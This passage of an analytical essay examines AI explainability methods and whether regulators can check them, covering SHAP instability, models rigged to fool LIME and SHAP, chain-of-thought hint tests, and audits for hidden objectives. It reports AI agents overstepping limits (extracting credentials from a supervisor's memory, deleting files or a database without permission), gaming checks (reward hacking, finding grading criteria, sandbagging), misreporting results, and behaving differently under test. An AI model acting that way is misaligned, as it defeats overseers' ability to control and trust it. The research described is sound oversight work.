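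That example is unusually bad for the German data. With the same type of neural network, the feature that ranked first on average kept first place in about 96% of runs. But on a larger credit dataset of 45,000 people, two runs ranked different features first in 42.9% of comparisons. A more sophisticated way of choosing the sample reduced this to 32.0%. Explanations were sometimes unstable even for high-confidence predictions.

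Hwang and colleagues think the likely reason is that several features often have attributions of nearly the same size, so a small change reorders them. When they measured only the numerical distance between explanations, they found almost no cause for concern. But the order would matter to a lender that used SHAP to choose the principal reasons for a refusal notice, because an applicant sees only the top few reasons.

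The lender could make the software draw the same sample every time, but this would hide the variation without improving the explanation. It could also replace the sample with a condensed summary of the whole dataset, which made repeated runs agree much more closely. An inspector who tested only for repeatability would therefore have chosen the summary. For one decision tree, however, 89% of the explanations based on a summary had a noticeably different top three from explanations based on the full data, compared with 6% for ordinary random samples.

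Using the full data is safer but slower. One set of explanations for 9,000 people, with samples of 100, took about 24 hours on a single powerful graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per person. A lender might reasonably object to spending hundreds of times as long on every applicant, but it could spend that long on the few who dispute a refusal.

### Choosing a convenient explanation

Engineers debugging their own model want the most informative explanation they can get, but a bank that has refused a loan may prefer one that the applicant will find hard to challenge. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that most legal demands for explanation arise where interests conflict, as the bank's and the applicant's do. Their experiments show how much choice the bank has over which explanation to give.

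Researchers used four methods to explain the same prediction about one person's income. SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the first of twelve features, while a method based on counterfactuals attributed the most to the ninth. On German credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant. Attributions also depend on the choice of reference data. In an artificial example with two groups of people, comparing someone with everybody instead of only her own group moved almost the entire attribution from one feature to another.

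These results don't prove that any of the explanations was false, since the methods measure different things and all 100 counterfactuals can be true of the model. A bank could therefore tell the truth and still withhold the counterfactual most useful for a complaint, as Huang and Grote warned. Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable whenever the two sides have opposed interests. This seems too strong for counterfactuals, since anyone who can run the model can check them. But they are right that checking each counterfactual does not stop a company from choosing which ones to give.

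Explanations can also look convincing when the model is worthless. Bordt and colleagues trained a classifier on breast cancer data until it was 96% accurate, then trained the same kind of classifier on randomly assigned diagnoses. The SHAP charts for the two were hard to tell apart.

A dishonest company could build its model to deceive the explanation method. LIME and SHAP explain a model by testing it on artificial cases, made by altering or mixing the features of real ones. Many of these cases do not resemble any real person, so a second program can learn to recognise them. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that decided solely by race or gender when a case looked real and by a harmless feature when it looked artificial. For most of the people they tested, the explanations ranked the harmless feature as the most important. LIME was easier to fool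 than SHAP.

Their experiment is a good reason not to clear a model of discrimination just because its SHAP charts show no sign of it, though it is not evidence that any lender rigs its models this way. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, go further and argue that no post-hoc method can certify a model as fair if the inspector can only send it queries. An inspector could still have caught the rigged models in the experiment by comparing their decisions about real people, which closely followed race or gender.

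### Scoring methods against the AI Act

The AI Act does not tell companies which explanation method to use. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) ranks ten methods to help companies choose. A legal expert on the team read the relevant articles of the Act and noted whom each explanation is for, what it must cover, and whether it comes before or after a decision. The team then translated these requirements into seven properties, grouped under faithfulness, robustness and complexity.

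The team decided that an explanation given to an affected person under Article 86 must name the features that influenced the output and no others. It must also be short, stable and at least partly resistant to manipulation. The documentation for authorities under Article 11 can be longer, but it must be complete and detailed. Properties that the team considered optional or only partly required count for less in the final score. The team also excluded methods that give the wrong kind of explanation. LIME, for instance, explains single predictions, so it cannot document a whole system in advance.

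Each method was rated from 1 to 5 on each property. SHAP had the highest overall score for every provision, with 0.80 out of 1 for Article 86, 0.84 for the operator's information under Articles 13 and 14, and 0.76 for Article 11.

This ranking depends heavily on the team's judgement. The team asked ChatGPT for initial ratings and changed all of them after reviewing the literature, but ran no new experiments on the methods. They checked that modest changes to the legal weights left the order intact, but did not vary the ratings themselves, which matter more.

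SHAP received 4 for stability because its attributions are "usually stable for a fixed model and input". Several rivals received 1 because their results vary between runs. Hwang and colleagues found that SHAP's results can vary between runs too. It also received 4 for resistance to manipulation, which is hard to reconcile with the experiments by Slack and colleagues. Lowering both ratings to 2 and applying the team's own formula for Article 86 removes SHAP's lead:

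| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, as published | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| SHAP, with both ratings lowered to 2 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP, which turns SHAP results into rules | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The remaining differences are too small to mean anything. SHAP's perfect score for faithfulness is also generous, because it depends on exact values, which companies often only approximate. Sovrano and colleagues warn that a high score does not prove legal compliance. Their list of properties is probably more useful than the ranking, because a regulator could ask a company to measure each property on its own model.

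### Planting a hint

SHAP and LIME do little to explain a long answer from a language model, but the model can write out its reasoning. Researchers test whether this stated reasoning is faithful by adding something to the question that they know will influence some answers, then checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

*CRoS* (2026) describes a careful version of the test. The researchers first select questions that the model answers correctly. They ask each one again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that an expert favours it. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very probably caused the change. A second language model then reads the reasoning and judges whether it acknowledges the hint's influence. The score is

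disclosure rate = (switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all answers that switched to the hinted one)

If the model switches to the expert's answer but its reasoning contains only an argument from chemistry, the case counts against it.

In *Lie to Me* (2026), Young credits Turpin and colleagues with introducing this approach in 2023. They biased prompts, for example by suggesting an answer, and found that the bias systematically changed the models' answers without appearing in the models' reasoning. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They used six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. When further training taught a model to exploit hints more often, it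 disclosed this in its reasoning less than 2% of the time.

Young extended the test to 12 models with publicly available parameters. He asked them 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints, and the hints changed 10,276 answers. The disclosure rate was 69.7% overall and ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently disclose more. Models disclosed 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of hints presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation.

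Someone who sees only the final answer learns much less. Using a rougher keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. A regulator that wants to rely on stated reasoning therefore needs to see the reasoning text.

### Why the figures differ so much

DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the Anthropic test and 74.8% in Young's, but these numbers do not show that reasoning became much more faithful between 2025 and 2026. Young's hints were more explicit, the model version may have changed, and the two studies judged disclosure differently.

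The choice of judge alone can make a large difference. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared three methods on the same 10,276 answers. A keyword search gave a disclosure rate of 74.4%. Adding a panel of three language models to review the cases without a keyword raised it to 82.6%, while a single stricter judge, Claude Sonnet 4, gave 69.7%. The model Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with the panel and seventh with the stricter judge.

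The disagreement was greatest for hints that cited an expert. A model might write that a professor favours answer B and then present its own argument for B. The keyword search counted this as disclosure, but the stricter judge required evidence that the model had relied on the professor. A regulator that set a minimum disclosure rate would also have to specify the hints and the judge, or companies could choose an easy test.

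### Hints that arrive through a tool

AI agents get much of their information from files, inboxes and websites rather than from the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues reported a test designed for this situation in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (August 2026). They gave 15 models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with clues about the user's views. Some clues summarized those views directly, and others were raw emails or browsing records from which the model had to infer them. The researchers put the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool, such as an email search.

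Gema and colleagues then checked whether the reasoning behind answers that matched the user's views recorded a decision to tailor them. For all 15 models, the reasoning did so less often when the clue was indirect, and also less often when the clue came through a tool rather than in the user's message. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Instructing the models to name their sources narrowed this gap for seven of them and widened it for four. For some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because their reasoning disclosed less of the influence of clues in the user's message. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning made little difference.

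This test is weaker than one with factual questions, because each issue had only two sides and some answers would have matched the user's views anyway, with no influence to disclose. The answers also matched least often when an indirect clue came through a tool, so coincidental matches may account for part of the gap. Even so, the result is a reason not to test an agent only with hints in the user's message.

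*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research that found stated reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't perform the task without it. A model can follow a hint about a multiple-choice question without writing anything down, but it may be unable to plan complicated work that way. Hint tests may therefore understate how much an inspector could learn from an agent's reasoning on a difficult task.

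These tests also concern reasoning that comes before an answer, so a good score would neither confirm nor refute Debevoise's warning about explanations given afterwards, such as the PocketOS agent's confession.

### Different justifications for the same decision

A company could also use a language model to write the reasons for decisions it did not make. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) tested whether models do this equally well for different groups. The study used 80 pairs of scenarios about hiring, credit, medical triage and legal judgments. The two people in each pair differed only in a demographic detail, usually signalled by a name, and the prompt stated the same decision for both. Five models then had to justify that decision.

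The justifications differed on all eight of Veldanda's measures, including length, tone and reading difficulty. The average difference in length was about 30 words, and was nearly six times as large for Qwen3 32B as for Llama 3.3 70B. He calls these differences systematic disparities between groups, but his test did not account for which person received the longer text. Almost any change to a prompt alters a model's wording, and he did not compare two names from the same group to see how much changing the name alone alters it.

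His other analysis, which tracked the direction of each difference, is more informative. Only four of its 25 comparisons were statistically significant, and about one would be expected by chance. Women received longer justifications than men, with more distinct reasons. Muslims received fewer distinct reasons than Christians, in slightly more difficult language, though this result comes from only eight scenarios. None of the differences by race was significant. Instructing two of the models to ignore personal characteristics, or to give everyone equally detailed explanations, did not significantly reduce the differences in length or tone.

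There is some evidence of unequal treatment, but much less than the headline result suggests. The experiment cannot show whether the justifications were faithful, because the models did not make the decisions. A regulator could check that everyone gets equally thorough reasons without learning whether any of them were the real reasons for the decisions.

### What a regulator could check for itself

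| Explanation | Independent check | Access needed | What the check would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model | Repeat the calculation and compare the result with the decision | The model and the applicant's data | Whether the rule is justified |
| Counterfactual | Make the stated change and run the model again | The version that made the decision, and the applicant's data | Better counterfactuals that the company left out |
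| Feature attribution | Recompute it with several samples and reference groups | The same, plus the reference data and settings | A model built to deceive the method |
| Stated reasoning | Plant hints in messages and tool results | Many runs, with the full reasoning visible | Whether the reasoning for one past answer was complete |
| Justification written by a language model | Compare the texts for matched cases | Ability to send prompts | Whether the reasons were the real ones |

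Interpretable models and counterfactuals are the easiest to check, because each provides a definite claim that an inspector can confirm or refute by running the model once, without having to understand its internals. For a feature attribution, an inspector can confirm that the company did the calculation correctly, but there may be no single correct list of reasons to compare it with.

Bordt and colleagues object that an examiner who has enough access to test explanations would do better to test the decisions directly. That is a good way to find discrimination, but applicants still receive explanations and cannot run the model to check them. A regulator could pick a few hundred refusal notices at random, rerun the cases and penalise any lender whose stated reasons were false. This would partly address Metikoš's complaint that companies have little incentive to be accurate.

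Such checks work only if the inspector has the version that made the decision. A company that updates its model every month would have to keep the old versions and record which one handled each case. It could also publish a cryptographic commitment to each version, as Kroll and colleagues proposed for decision rules, so that it could not give the inspector a model with fewer faults instead.

Stated reasoning is harder to verify after the fact. An inspector can estimate how often a model's stated reasoning omits a particular kind of influence, but cannot remove an unknown influence from a past case to see whether the answer changes.

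## Whether explanations help producers find and correct faults

A rejected loan applicant can use an explanation if it gives her grounds for a complaint. The engineers who produce the model have to find out what caused the fault and under what conditions it will return, and they then need evidence that their repair worked. When a coding agent deletes a database, as happened at PocketOS, the cause might be the training data, the instructions or a missing permission check, and each needs a different repair. Unlike applicants, producers have the model and its training data, and they can rerun the model thousands of times or retrain it with one thing changed.

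### What companies use explanations for

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at some thirty organisations. Engineers were the most common users of explanations, mainly to check and debug their own models. Of the paper's eight examples of explanations in use, five were for engineers and the others were for loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators, so none was for the people the model judged. Data scientists who did not yet use explanations hoped to learn from them why a model did badly on certain inputs, which features it could do without, and how changes in incoming data would affect its results.

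Later research suggests that the tools have spread. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical studies, reports that practitioners increasingly customise SHAP and LIME for their audiences. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study with news recommendation engineers, cites research finding that engineers in many fields use explanations mainly to debug and develop models. It also cites a finding that data scientists often trust the tools too much and misuse them.

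The popularity of explanation tools is weak evidence that they find faults. Many of the organisations that Bhatt and colleagues studied judged explanations by whether they matched an expert's intuition. An engineer can catch an absurd rule that way, but she may dismiss a true explanation of a strange model or miss a fault that looks sensible. A better test is to plant a fault in a model and see whether the explanation reveals it.

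### Suspected and unsuspected faults

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained an image classifier on birds pasted onto a sky and dogs pasted onto a bamboo forest. The model learned to classify by background. When shown only sky or bamboo, it still named the matching animal 97% of the time. Feature attributions, which appear as heat maps for images, correctly highlighted the background.

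The heat maps were much less useful for other faults. When the researchers gave 10% of the training images the wrong label, the heat maps for those images looked much the same as the ones from a model trained on the right labels. Some methods even produced the same heat map after the researchers had reset the upper layers of the network, which should have changed the map drastically.

The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. The testers saw its predictions with heat maps and rated how likely they were to recommend it for sale, from 1 to 5. The median rating for a model that relied on image backgrounds was 2 or 3, depending on the type of heat map, so many people had doubts but did not firmly reject it. They were more decisive about the model trained on wrong labels, which got 1 or 2, but most of them based this on its predictions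 rather than the heat maps.

Backgrounds are fairly easy to spot if the engineer thinks to look at them. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when the engineer does not know what to look for. One of their models estimated bone age from hand X-rays. They added a hospital's tag to the training images of children who had not reached puberty, and the model learned to treat the tag as a sign of that age group.

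If an engineer suspected the tag, she could see from the heat map of a tagged image that the model relied on it. Heat maps of untagged images had no tag to highlight. The faulty model's heat maps did differ from those of a sound model, but an engineer who does not know about a fault rarely has a sound copy for comparison. When the fault was a blurred background, the heat maps did not reveal it even when the researchers knew what to look for. The heat maps also gave false alarms by highlighting the tag in models that did not use it.

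In a second experiment, 200 people rated models after seeing either predictions alone or predictions with one of three types of explanation. Those who had not been warned about possible faults gave the faulty model a median rating of 4 out of 5 when they saw only predictions and 3 when they also saw an explanation. The explanations made them more hesitant, but not enough to reject the model. Among people who had been warned, only those using a method called TCAV rejected it. TCAV measures how far a prediction depends on a concept that the tester names in advance, so the tester must already have some suspicion about what is wrong.

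A producer who suspects a specific fault can often test for it without any explanation. To confirm the fault in their faulty models, Adebayo and colleagues added the tag to untagged images and counted how often the model's answer switched to the age group associated with the tag. They classed a model as faulty only if this happened more than 85% of the time. A producer could use the same count to check whether a repair had worked.

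### Looking inside the model

Mechanistic interpretability might help with unsuspected faults, because it examines what happens between input and output. A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces an answer. Researchers often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list as a combination of a few recurring patterns. They call these internal patterns features, a term also used for inputs such as income. To label a feature, they look at the texts in which it is most active. To test the label, they can add the pattern to the activations or subtract it while the model runs, which is called steering, and see how the model's behaviour changes.

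Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), a report on the model's tests, describes an early version of the model that was working as a coding agent. It had to submit a signed bug fix but lacked the credentials to sign it. When it reported this, the user objected that it had managed before. The agent then searched the file system for access tokens and tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it.

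A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active at several points in this episode. When the researchers reran it with the feature turned down, the model searched for credentials less often and kept to ordinary methods. Turning the feature up also reduced the searching, because the model more often called the task unsafe and refused. But in some other situations, a moderate increase made misbehaviour more common, and only a larger one led to refusals. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and a negative association with it. The label was roughly right, but a producer that relied on it to choose a repair could have made the model more dangerous in other situations.

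The researchers also collected real sessions in which the model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. They cut each session off just before the destructive action and had the model continue from there many times. Steering the model towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, while steering it towards frustration or perfectionism made it deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions. Few engineers would have guessed this from reading the sessions. Even without steering, a producer can rerun the shortened sessions on a repaired model and count how often the fault returns.

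### Two analysts, one model

Researchers also look for circuits, sets of connections in a network that together perform a task. One common task is completing a sentence such as "After Priya and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to". To find the circuit that produces "Priya", an analyst can replace the signal on one connection with the signal it carries when the model processes an altered sentence, then measure how much worse the answer becomes. The connections with the largest effects form the circuit. Faster methods estimate these effects without testing every connection separately.

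The analyst must choose how to alter the sentence, how to measure the damage and how many connections to keep. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested how much such choices matter in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 32,491 connections of this kind. He varied seven choices, using only options from published software, and converted each resulting circuit into a statement that a producer might file under the AI Act.

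A total of 7,561 combinations of settings produced a statement, and 73.2% of pairs of these statements disagreed. The most common statement attributed the behaviour mainly to the network's early layers, and the next most common attributed it to the late layers. Half of all pairs of circuits shared no more than about 4% of their connections. The circuits agreed more than random sets of connections of the same size did, so the method's results are not purely chance. But even when Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and looked only at which layers mattered most, 27.1% of pairs disagreed.

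This was one task on one small model, and more than half of the combinations yielded no circuit. A standards body could make analysts agree by fixing every setting, but that would not make their answer correct, just as fixing the sample would not make a SHAP explanation correct.

### Searching for a hidden objective

A fault is harder to find if the model has learned to conceal it. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue and conceal an objective that was a form of reward hacking, or getting high scores in training without doing what the scores were meant to encourage. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The result is encouraging, but four attempts on one model are too few to show which tools helped. In another 2025 exercise, Taylor and colleagues found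 that seeing only inputs and outputs was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

Sheshadri and colleagues compared the tools more systematically. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent then investigated every model 16 times with each tool. The agent succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

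With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which raised this to 58.0%, used another language model to write many fragments of text that the suspect model then continued outside the usual conversation format. None of the tools that read or altered activations did as well. Steering the suspect model towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%, partly because the steered model often reported faults it did not have.

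Internal tools did help in some cases. One model was trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in only 1 of 16 runs when it could only talk to the model. It succeeded in 8 when it could also see features from a sparse autoencoder, which pointed it towards AI policy. But two tools that needed no internal access reached 15. Another model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that just returned the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder found useful evidence, in the form of features about the format of programming problems, but the agent formed no suspicion specific enough to test. It asked general coding questions and missed the cheating.

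Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the suspect model. For the group of models that was hardest to investigate, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and most tools did worse than plain conversation. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may use the tools better.

Naturally occurring faults could be harder to find than planted ones because a model may never mention them. *How to train your model organism* (2026), which also tested an auditing agent on models with planted biases, found that the agent's success without tools for inspecting a model's internals correlated strongly (0.79) with how readily the model described its bias.

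### Internal analysis before release

Anthropic used internal analysis in its assessments of several models in 2026. It tried this as a practical tool for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and by April it was monitoring Mythos Preview's training on a large scale. Researchers chose features linked to concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, and software flagged training episodes in which one of them was unusually active. In one flagged episode, the model searched the file system for the criteria used to grade its work and found them. The monitoring was clearly useful, because Anthropic sometimes corrected the training problems it revealed. But it worked mostly from a list of known concerns and could flag an episode only once the behaviour had begun.

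These analyses explain only selected episodes and a few types of behaviour, which is far from explaining the whole model. Anthropic found more cheating on tasks and more overeager behaviour in the finished model than in the version before the last stage of training. It struggled to trace these changes to particular features, partly because a feature's effect often changed during training. In some cases it found a likely cause simply by searching the training data for commands or phrases from the unwanted behaviour. Finding a cause in the data is more useful to a producer, which can remove the examples and retrain the model.

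In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described the use of a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) had introduced it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. The description is much easier to read than a list of features, but a good reconstruction does not prove that it is true. Anthropic had warned in April that a similar tool could make up details.

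In one case, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that one strategy had won decisively in its test runs. The transcript alone showed that the claim was false, because the model had no means of running code. Based on the autoencoder's output, the model also seemed to represent the test as invented, which suggests that it had not simply made a mistake. In June, Anthropic had reported a similar finding about Mythos 5, whose internals indicated that it represented reckless actions as transgressive while taking them. Such findings can help a producer choose a fix, because restating a rule will probably do little if the model already represents its action as a violation.

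This work is mainly diagnostic. Anthropic ran the September analysis on transcripts that its behavioural monitoring had already flagged, using activations from an early version of the model.

The best evidence that explanations have predictive value comes from research on whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested. In April, Anthropic's tools found signs that Mythos Preview represented its situation as a test in 7.6% of its turns in simulated scenarios, usually without mentioning it in its output, compared with about 0.3% in ordinary use inside the company. When researchers suppressed these representations in an earlier version, that version became modestly more likely to cooperate with misuse. Anthropic could infer that its tests might slightly understate such behaviour. More tests of the same kind would not have revealed this.

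That predicts a general tendency, but not what an agent will do in a situation nobody has tried. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Producers still seem to discover new kinds of fault mainly by observing behaviour, and then use internal tools to investigate them.

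### Whether a law could require internal analysis

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) observes that regulators usually leave the method of explanation to the company. The AI Act does the same when it requires documentation of a system's "general logic". Mahale calls mechanistic interpretability the obvious source of such evidence, but a producer can also describe its design choices and test results, so it can comply even if the circuits it finds are unstable. Unstable circuits would still be poor evidence to file, because another competent analyst might have told the authority the opposite.

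A more ambitious law could require producers to prove that a model contains no mechanism for, say, deceiving its overseers. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes this kind of verification as largely unsolved, even for models whose parameters are public. In the hardest group of models that Sheshadri and colleagues built, the investigator missed the planted behaviour in more than three-quarters of runs. If producers had to certify that they had found nothing, the easiest way to comply would be to search as little as possible.

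Lawmakers could already require evidence about repairs. After a serious fault, a producer would have to keep the model version and the relevant training records, recreate the fault, and show how often it occurred before and after the repair. The tests would have to cover both the original situation and variations on it, because a repair may work only in the case that prompted it. Internal analysis could support the producer's account of the cause.

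For the most capable models, a law could also give qualified outside testers access to activations. Otherwise, when a model's parameters are secret, only the company can use these tools, and it decides which episodes to publish. The law should not name a particular technique, because the tools are changing too quickly. Anthropic's published analysis relied heavily on sparse autoencoders in April and on natural language autoencoders by September.

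## Experiments with people who receive explanations

A regulator with access to a model can rerun it to check an explanation, but a loan officer or doctor usually has to judge from what is on the screen. The AI Act's human oversight duty relies on people like these to notice when a system goes wrong, and the right to contest a decision relies on affected people to do the same. Both rest on the assumption that an explanation helps its recipient tell a wrong output from a right one. Researchers have tested this assumption many times, mostly on people who receive AI advice and much less often on people whose own cases an AI system helps decide.

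### Measuring whether people notice errors

In a typical experiment, people work through a series of cases with advice from an AI system. One group sees only the advice, and another also sees an explanation. The researchers know the right answers and make sure some of the advice is wrong. They count how often people accept right advice and how often they reject wrong advice.

They need both counts because overall accuracy can mislead. Suppose each case has two possible answers. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, and people accept right advice at rate *a* and reject wrong advice at rate *r*, then

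accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *r*

Someone who accepts every answer from an AI that is right 75% of the time will also be right 75% of the time. An explanation can therefore raise people's accuracy just by making them accept more answers, even if they get no better at spotting errors.

Asking people how much they trust a system can't replace measuring how they behave. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that people can trust a system highly just because it agrees with them. They reviewed 22 studies that measured behaviour. In 20 of these, participants gave their own answer before seeing the system's advice, so the researchers could tell whether the advice had corrected a mistake or caused one.

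### Used cars, incomes and school grades

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment on used-car prices. The researchers recruited 240 people in Germany and Austria who had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars but were not dealers. Each person saw the photographs and specifications for 16 listings, along with advice from GPT-5.1, and decided whether each asking price was reasonable or too high. The researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right for 75% of them, according to three car experts. Half the participants also received written explanations from the model.

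People given explanations accepted right advice in 74.6% of cases, compared with 69.9% without them. They rejected wrong advice in 37.7% of cases, compared with 40.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By the formula above, explanations raised accuracy from 62.4% to 65.4%. Both groups would have done better by always following the AI. If the AI had been right only half the time and people had behaved the same way, the gain would have shrunk from three percentage points to about one.

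Explanations may have slightly improved people's judgement. With explanations, people accepted correct advice 12.3 percentage points more often than wrong advice, compared with 9.9 points without them. But the experiment was too small to distinguish such a slight improvement from chance.

Mishra and colleagues also tested a kind of openness by showing some participants the separate verdicts that the model had reached from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. When the two verdicts agreed, participants who saw them rejected wrong advice 25.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those who did not. Agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right, because the researchers had fixed its accuracy at 75% whether or not the verdicts matched. When the verdicts conflicted, seeing them made almost no difference. Showing users more of a system's intermediate results can therefore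 make them less likely to catch its errors.

The participants never learned whether their answers were right, so they could not discover which signals were useful. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (May 2026) did provide this feedback in their experiment, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They asked 320 people online to predict either whether someone earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three-quarters also saw a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

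People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone, but no type of explanation significantly changed their accuracy. An unplanned analysis suggested that much of the extra reliance occurred when the prediction was wrong. The researchers had expected persuasive explanations to reduce accuracy, but they did not find this, and the extremely persuasive ones mainly made people slower.

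GPT-4o is now an old model, and participants could not ask it follow-up questions. The task also gave them little to check, because knowing a stranger's age, education and marital status is enough to follow an argument about his likely income but not to confirm it.

### Earlier experiments

Both results resemble findings from before language models became common. In 2021 Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that showing people how a model had reached its prediction could make them less likely to notice large errors. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to people focusing on the model's reasoning instead of the case. The finding gives reason to doubt that interpretable models will make human oversight work, because a person can follow every step of a calculation and still miss that its result is absurd.

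Also in 2021, Bansal and colleagues examined whether explanations help a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone. The explanations made people more likely to accept the system's advice whether it was right or wrong. In a meta-analysis the following year, Schemmer and colleagues found that AI advice improved people's performance, but explanations added nothing on average. Mishra and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

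Explanations can have an average effect of zero because some help and others harm. Raees and Papangelis reviewed studies that tested explanations and other aids. Seven of the studies found that the aid improved people's reliance on AI, five found that it made it worse, and six found no clear effect. One of the more successful aids was "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they can accept the AI's advice, for example by requiring them to commit to an answer first. This takes more effort, so an employer that bought the AI system to save time may be reluctant to use cognitive forcing.

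### When checking is easier than starting again

Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations could make people less likely to follow wrong advice. Their participants solved mazes with an AI system's help, and some saw an explanation that highlighted the system's route. Checking whether a highlighted route runs into a wall is much easier than solving a large maze. In a small maze, people could find the way themselves almost as easily as they could check the route, and the explanation made little difference.

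A 2026 experiment had an even better result. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 science and engineering students ten difficult logic questions from the LSAT. They chose questions on which ChatGPT-5 had answered six correctly and four incorrectly. One group saw only the model's answers, and another also saw its explanations. Unlike the car buyers, these students became better at both accepting right answers and correcting wrong ones:

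| | Cars, no explanation | Cars, explanation | LSAT, no explanation | LSAT, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 69.9% | 74.6% | 62.5% | 89.2% |
| Answered correctly despite wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 62.4% | 65.4% | 48.5% | 72.5% |
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 75% | 75% | 60% | 60% |

Students who received explanations did better than the AI did alone, which is rare in such experiments. They still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected. Each group had only 20 members, so the true effect could be much smaller.

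The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing picture in a pattern. In one study, 27 students answered 37.0% of puzzles correctly on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy.

A likely reason is that an LSAT question comes with a text, so a student can compare each step of the explanation with it and see where the argument fails. A student checking a verbal explanation of a visual puzzle has to turn the words back into shapes, which may be nearly as hard as solving the puzzle. Cohen and colleagues suggest something similar, but the model and the quality of the explanations also differed between the tasks, so they could not isolate the cause. Payment was probably not the reason, since students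 earned the same amount for each correct answer in both tasks.

The used-car explanations were hard to check for another reason: they described how the model had reached its answer but added no evidence about the car. Mishra and colleagues draw on Fok and Weld's 2024 argument that explanations help when people can use them to confirm or reject an answer.

This suggests that a regulator should ask what the recipient can check an explanation against. If a lender's software displays that an applicant owes $40,000 to a named bank, a loan officer can check this against her file in a minute. He has nothing to compare with a statement that her debts contributed 0.3 to her risk score. Even the first explanation helps him find only errors that can be detected from the file, so it would not show him that the model gives debt far too much weight.

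### True details about a discriminatory model

An explanation that contains nothing false can also make people worse at recognising a bad system. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model of bar exam results that predicted failure for every Black man and success for every other law graduate. The model was 93.7% accurate because most candidates pass, but predicting success for everybody would have been slightly more accurate.

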